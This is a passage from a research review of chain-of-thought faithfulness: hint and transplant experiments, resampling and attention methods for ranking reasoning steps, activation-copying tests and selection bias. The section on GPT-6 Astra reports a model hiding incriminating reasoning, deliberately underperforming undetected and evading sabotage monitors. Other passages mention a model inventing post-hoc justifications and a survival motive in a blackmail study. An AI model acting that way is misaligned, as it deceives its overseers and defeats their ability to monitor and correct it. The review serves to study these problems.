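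So a trace can omit the hint and still carry part of its effect, which agrees with the transplant experiment. That doesn't make the trace an honest account. Barez and colleagues describe a case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but its internal activity indicated that it had worked backward from 4 to find that value. Pasting this derivation under the question without the hint would probably raise the chance that the model answers 4, so the indirect effect would be positive even though the model made up the argument to reach that answer.

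Macar and colleagues favor interpreting hinted traces as genuine but biased reasoning. They point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model adopted the hint and then justified it. This is a good argument about hints in general, but it is less persuasive about the cases in these experiments, where the hint succeeded, because a model could weigh the hint fairly on most questions and rationalize it on the rest.

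### Looking for the missing cause inside the model

If the text omits a cause, the model's activations may still reveal it. Zaman and Srivastava decoded activations from the middle of traces that contained none of the hint's words. Hint-related words such as "professor" appeared in the decoded output near the word "answer", after transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The model was therefore still processing the hint while writing about something else, though decoding a word doesn't show that it affected the next sentence.

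In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into a limited number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a trace, remove them, and measure how far the answer's probability drops. In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared features lowered that probability much more than removing the same number of other active features. In a case study, some of the shared concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the trace.

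This supports the general point that text omits causes, but it is weaker evidence about the trace than the term "faithfulness" suggests. The researchers used only questions on which the model gave the same answer both ways, and they read the activations at the point where it gives that answer. The shared features will therefore include whatever promotes that answer, and removing them would lower the answer's probability even if the trace had been useless.

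### When the model needs the text

A model can follow a hint without written reasoning, by copying the suggested answer and filling the trace with anything that fits. But in a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results to use them later. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) state what this means for oversight in the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Du and colleagues cite that paper and a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This fits the earlier finding that planted errors often carry through to the answer on tasks where the model can't easily recalculate the result.

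METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than whether they always contain everything relevant, and concludes that they might. METR suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can be very informative about how a model carried out a complicated task.

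A chain of thought need not contain the model's reason for choosing the task. A preference for one applicant, like the wish to survive in the blackmail study, can affect the outcome even if the model never writes it down. The hint experiments and METR's results are therefore easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for monitoring, but warn that even a moderate rate of omission is dangerous when people rely on them. They used GPT-4o to classify a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from excerpts, and 21.7% based their method or safety argument on the trace as an account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

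### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

The experiments above mostly used small or older models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that traces have become less useful to monitors with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The technology news site The Stack quotes stronger wording from the system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from the chain of thought.

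OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in text that looks unrelated, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the argument from necessity still holds for Astra, but only for harder tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

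A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the same limit. The card reports how often Astra reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI renamed this measure "verbalized metagaming" and stressed that it covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. A lower rate could mean either that a model thinks about its graders less or that it writes about them less.

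A model with better control over its trace could leave out incriminating thoughts and still write steps that change its answer. Resampling would measure the effects of those steps correctly, but the ranking would cover only the reasoning the model wrote down, which may be a smaller part of the whole than if it had less control.

To check this, outside researchers would need Astra's raw traces and a way to restart the model from the middle of one. Bogdan, Macar, Du and their colleagues had both because they studied models with public weights. OpenAI monitors Astra's full traces internally, but its safety overview doesn't report any resampling of them or mention whether outside researchers could do it.

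## Which kinds of step matter most, and do the methods agree?

Bogdan and colleagues compare kinds of step by sorting the sentences of a trace into eight types, adapted from an earlier framework. The examples below fit the date question.

| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the problem | I need the number of days from 3 March to 20 June. |
| Planning | States or chooses a method | I'll count month by month. |
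| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact without calculating | March has 31 days. |
| Computation | Calculates or rearranges | 28 + 30 + 31 + 20 = 109. |
| Uncertainty | Expresses doubt or backtracks | Wait, should I count 3 March itself? |
| Consolidation | Gathers intermediate results | So the four months give 109 days. |
| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | 171 − 62 is also 109, so that's correct. |
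| Final answer | States the answer | The answer is 109 days. |

GPT-4o reads the problem and the whole trace, split into numbered sentences, and labels each sentence by type. Its instructions allow several labels per sentence, but the analysis uses one. In the 20 traces, 32.7% of sentences were computation, 20.1% fact retrieval, 15.5% planning and 14.0% uncertainty. Final answers made up 0.7%, or about 20 sentences.

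The boundaries between types are loose. Under the instructions, "proposing alternative plans" counts as uncertainty, which describes step 13 of the trace about 66666 rather well, but GPT-4o labeled that step as planning. GPT-4o also labeled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as planning, although that step explains a discrepancy rather than planning anything. Still, the labels aren't arbitrary, since a linear probe recovered them from the reasoning model's activations with an average F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect, on problems the probe wasn't trained on.

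### The rankings by type

| Method | Model | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH | Computation scores highest | Bogdan and colleagues |
| Counterfactual importance | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | Planning and uncertainty score above computation and fact retrieval | Bogdan and colleagues |
| Receiver heads | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | Planning, uncertainty and self-checking receive the most attention | Bogdan and colleagues |
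| True-Thinking Score | Several open models | Mathematics | Most low-scoring steps are calculations | Zhao and colleagues |
| Self-advantage, thinking off | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME and GSM8K | Right answers: uncertainty and self-checking. Wrong answers: final answers | Du and colleagues |
| Self-advantage, thinking on | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME and GSM8K | Right answers: computation and uncertainty. Wrong answers: final answers, then several other types | Du and colleagues |
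| Smallest sufficient set | Five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters | HARP and MATH-500 | Little relation to type | Nikankin and colleagues |

Forced answering and counterfactual importance give different results on the same traces because forced answering identifies the calculation that produces the answer but misses the plan that led to it.

Two opposing biases could also affect the comparison between planning and computation under counterfactual importance. Fewer replacements for calculations pass the similarity filter, so their scores rest on fewer rollouts, and small samples inflate estimates of KL divergence. For a step with no effect and two possible answers, the estimate averages about 0.01 nats with 100 rollouts on each side and about 0.055 with 10 against 100. Planning still scored higher than computation despite this bias. As mentioned earlier, the filter also probably discards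 replacements that differ from a calculation only in a number, which would lower the scores of calculations. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

Most steps with low True-Thinking Scores are calculations, even though this score also relies on forced answers. Calculations could still have the highest average score of any type. Suppose that 50 of 100 steps are calculations, of which 45 score 0 and five score 0.4. Of the other 50 steps, 30 score 0 and 20 score 0.02. Calculations then make up 60% of the steps that score zero, but their average is 0.04, five times that of the other steps. Computation is also the most common type in the traces Bogdan and colleagues labeled, so we should expect many calculations in any large group of steps. Redundancy probably lowers some of their scores too, because a model can often redo a corrupted sum from the numbers before it.

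### Why planning drops out of the advantage results

In traces with right answers, Du and colleagues don't find planning among the leading step types. One likely reason is that they labeled paragraphs, while Bogdan and colleagues labeled sentences. A paragraph may open with "Let me try decimal instead" and then carry out the conversion. If the labeling model classifies the whole paragraph as computation, the plan's effect is attributed to computation, whereas a sentence-level study would attribute it to planning.

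A 1.7-billion-parameter model also makes more arithmetic mistakes than a 14-billion-parameter one, so getting a calculation right changes its chance of answering correctly by more. This can't be the whole explanation, because at least with thinking off, the ranking of step types was largely stable from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder datasets, though not on GSM8K.

The lack of a similarity filter doesn't explain the difference either. Without one, steps that the model tends to repeat get a lower advantage, and these are more often calculations than plans.

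The two studies also summarize the scores differently. Bogdan and colleagues average the importance of all sentences of a type, while Du and colleagues report how many steps of a type are consequential. A type with a few very large effects can score high on the first measure and low on the second.

### Checks and final answers

Self-checking gets much attention from receiver heads but has low counterfactual importance. Most checks come in the second half of a trace, when the answer may already be nearly settled, so a check can change little. Later sentences can still refer back to the check, which is all that receiver heads measure. Position affects other types as well. Problem setup comes near the start and has fairly high counterfactual importance, while final answers come near the end and have the lowest. Researchers would need to compare different types at similar points in the trace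 to separate the effect of type from that of position.

When Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer with thinking off, its checks were often consequential. It writes few checks in this mode, so the estimate is uncertain. A model that rarely checks may do so mainly when something looks wrong, which would make each check more useful than a routine one.

Steps that state the final answer rank last in counterfactual importance but first in self-advantage when the answer is wrong. The counterfactual ranking rests on very few sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues excluded every sentence after the model had converged on an answer. The self-advantage ranking comes from a small model that, in Du and colleagues' interpretation, often makes up its wrong answer at the very end. Stating such an answer changes the outcome far more than stating one the model has worked toward over many steps.

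Whether a step belongs to the smallest sufficient set depends on what else the trace contains. This would explain why Nikankin and colleagues found little relation between a step's type and whether it could be removed.

### A test outside mathematics

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day project on legal reasoning, found instead that the sentences whose replacement changed the verdict were mostly fact retrieval, not planning.

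A project this short can't establish a general rule, but the result is plausible. In a mathematics problem, most attempts recall the same formulas, so recalling one has little effect on the answer. In a criminal case, a model can choose among many true facts, and its choice may determine whether it answers guilty or innocent. The résumé study similarly found that the candidate's name influenced which true statements the model made. A type of step seems to matter most where the model could easily have written something else that led to a different outcome. In competition mathematics, that step is often the choice of method.

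### How closely the methods agree on single steps

Bogdan and colleagues compared their methods using Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated the correlation within each of their 20 traces and averaged the results.

| Methods compared | Correlation | 95% interval | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
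| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 | 18 of 20 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, for steps fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 | – |
| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 | – |

"Resampling" here means a sentence's effect on later sentences, so none of these figures shows whether the methods agree about what changes the final answer.

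Correlations this consistent are very unlikely to be chance, but they are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that attention suppression and resampling agree on which of two links between steps is stronger 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.34, they would agree about 61% of the time. For receiver heads, the correlation with resampling is 0.22. Of the 14 or so sentences that receiver heads place in the top tenth of a 144-sentence trace, only two or three would also be in the top tenth according to resampling, compared with one or two by chance. Receiver heads can therefore help a little in choosing which sentences to resample, but they can't replace resampling. The legal project also found only a weak correlation between attention and causal importance.

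Bogdan and colleagues call the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Noise does lower correlations. If half of the variation in the resampling scores were noise and the suppression scores had none, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.20. If three quarters were noise, the true correlation would be 0.40. Bogdan and colleagues could have estimated the noise without new rollouts by splitting the existing ones in half and comparing the scores from each half.

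The correlations may also be too high, because a sentence usually has more influence on the next few sentences than on distant ones. Two methods that both detect this decline will correlate even if their results are otherwise unrelated. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher for nearby steps because resampling mostly measures direct effects at short distances. But the decline is also steepest at short distances, so the comparison should control for distance.

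Methods that agree only weakly on single sentences can still agree better on sentence types. Averaging over hundreds of planning sentences removes most of the noise in the individual scores, so two methods can both rank planning highly while disagreeing about most planning sentences. A finding about planning sentences in general is therefore poor evidence that a particular plan mattered.

### Predicting what the answer should become

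When two methods disagree, researchers can't check directly which one is right, because nobody has a list of the steps that mattered. They can repeat a measurement with new rollouts, as Du and colleagues did for their noise ceilings, but a biased method can give the same wrong ranking every time. Wei and colleagues compare rankings using perturbation curves, which remove the top-ranked steps first, but this favors methods that resemble the test. Researchers can also test the methods on a task with known dependencies, such as addition with carries.

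A stricter test predicts the new answer before changing a step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built puzzles for this purpose out of invented words. Suppose that the prompt contains these facts:

- The mib of Dorvan is Selk.
- The tas of Selk is Prout.
- The tas of Runo is Wesk.

The question asks for the tas of the mib of Dorvan. The model writes "Step 1: Selk" and answers Prout. In a second version of the prompt, the mib of Dorvan is Runo, so the model writes "Step 1: Runo". The researchers copy the activations at "Runo" into the first run, where the model wrote "Selk", and let the model continue. If the model uses the content of that step, its answer should change to Wesk, the tas of Runo. An accidental disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly that word, so this test gives stronger evidence than one that accepts any wrong answer,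 such as the steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

The puzzles needed two to six lookups, called hops. The researchers also ran the usual behavioral test on the same steps, replacing "Selk" with "Runo" in the text and letting the model continue. The table shows how often the answer changed to the predicted one.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable questions, out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
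| Activations copied | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Text edited | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Gap on matched steps (percentage points) | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Activations copied, 2 hops | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Activations copied, 6 hops | 75–79% | 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, copying the same activations to an unrelated position produced the predicted answer 11.3% of the time, and copying them after the model had answered never did. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the copied activations did. The gap between the tests was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 points on six-hop questions. The score for copied activations hardly changed with the number of hops, so the gap must have narrowed because text edits worked less often on longer questions.

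Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on stated steps, and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds. The gap is real, but part of it probably comes from the copying. They replaced activations at one layer, so the model could still read the original word from the layers below. In a control experiment, they changed the underlying fact in the prompt by the same technique, and the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time. They treat this as the most that copying could achieve, yet text editing exceeded it. (By these figures, copying at a stated step reached about 93% of that maximum, not the 96% given in the paper.)

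The two tests also measure different things. Editing the text shows whether the answer depends on the written word, which most methods in this field aim to measure, while copying activations shows whether the answer depends on what the model represents at that word in one layer. A model that reads "Runo" and looks up its tas is using the written step, even if copying activations at layer 8 doesn't produce the same result as editing the text.

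This test can't rank types of step, because every step in these puzzles is a lookup necessary for the answer. Adding steps that are irrelevant by design would show whether a method can distinguish them from necessary ones.

### How the choice of traces changes the result

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only the questions that each model had answered correctly in the requested format. This removed 10% of the questions for the larger model but more than half for the smaller one, so the two scores come from different sets of questions.

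Most studies of step importance select their material in some way, and the choice can affect which types look important:

- Nikankin and colleagues kept only traces with right answers, which excludes the traces in which Du and colleagues found final answers to be most often consequential.
- Bogdan and colleagues chose problems of middling difficulty, where a different plan has a good chance of changing the outcome.
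- Scalena and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer without reasoning, where calculations may only confirm what it already knows.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate the effect of keeping only right answers. Consider a test that changes an intermediate value and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Suppose that half of 100 questions are easy and half are hard, with the following results:

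| Questions | Number | Answered right | Pass the test | Answered right and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60 | 42 |

The model passes on 60% of all questions, and on 42 of the 60 it answered correctly, or 70%. But its pass rate is 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, whether or not it answered correctly. The overall rate is 10 points higher among correct answers only because easy questions make up three quarters of them but half of the full set.

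In general, let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is right and $A$ be 1 if the model passes the test. The gap between the pass rate among right answers and the pass rate overall is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

The covariance measures whether right answers and passes tend to occur together. In the example, it is 0.42 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.06, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.10. If the two are unrelated, or if the model answers everything correctly, the gap is zero.

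Pan and Pan measured this gap on 1,000 arithmetic problems with GLM-5.3, which solved 515 of them. The model passed the test on 507 of the 1,000 problems (50.7%) and on 299 of the 515 it had solved (58.1%), a gap of 7.4 points. It solved problems with fewer steps more often, which accounted for 43% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but the intervals for the first two include zero.

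The calculation is sound, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether these models use their written reasoning. Instead of editing a trace, the researchers gave the model a new version of the problem with one intermediate value filled in, and the model passed if it solved that version. Both scores therefore measure how well it solves nearly the same problem, so we would expect them to be related. Editing a trace could produce a larger or smaller gap.

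Selecting only right answers can also reverse a comparison between models. In a case that Pan and Pan constructed, one model relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and another 70%, but among right answers the figures are 50% and 31%. The order reverses because, in this case, reasoning almost never succeeds unless the model also has a shortcut to the answer, and the first model has one far more often. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main experiments, so the reversal remains a theoretical possibility.

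They recommend using all traces whenever the test works on both right and wrong answers, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers. Their review of 18 papers shows that the choice of traces can vary within a single study. *Thought Anchors* uses equal numbers of right and wrong traces for MATH, but only right ones for the MMLU analysis in its latest version.

Even a sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong traces doesn't match what a model normally writes. If R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves a problem 70% of the time, wrong traces are 30% of its output but half of the sample. Any type of step that matters mainly in wrong traces will then look more important than it usually is. Bogdan and colleagues could correct this by weighting the correct trace for each problem by the model's success rate and the wrong trace by its failure rate. They had already estimated these rates when they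 chose the problems.
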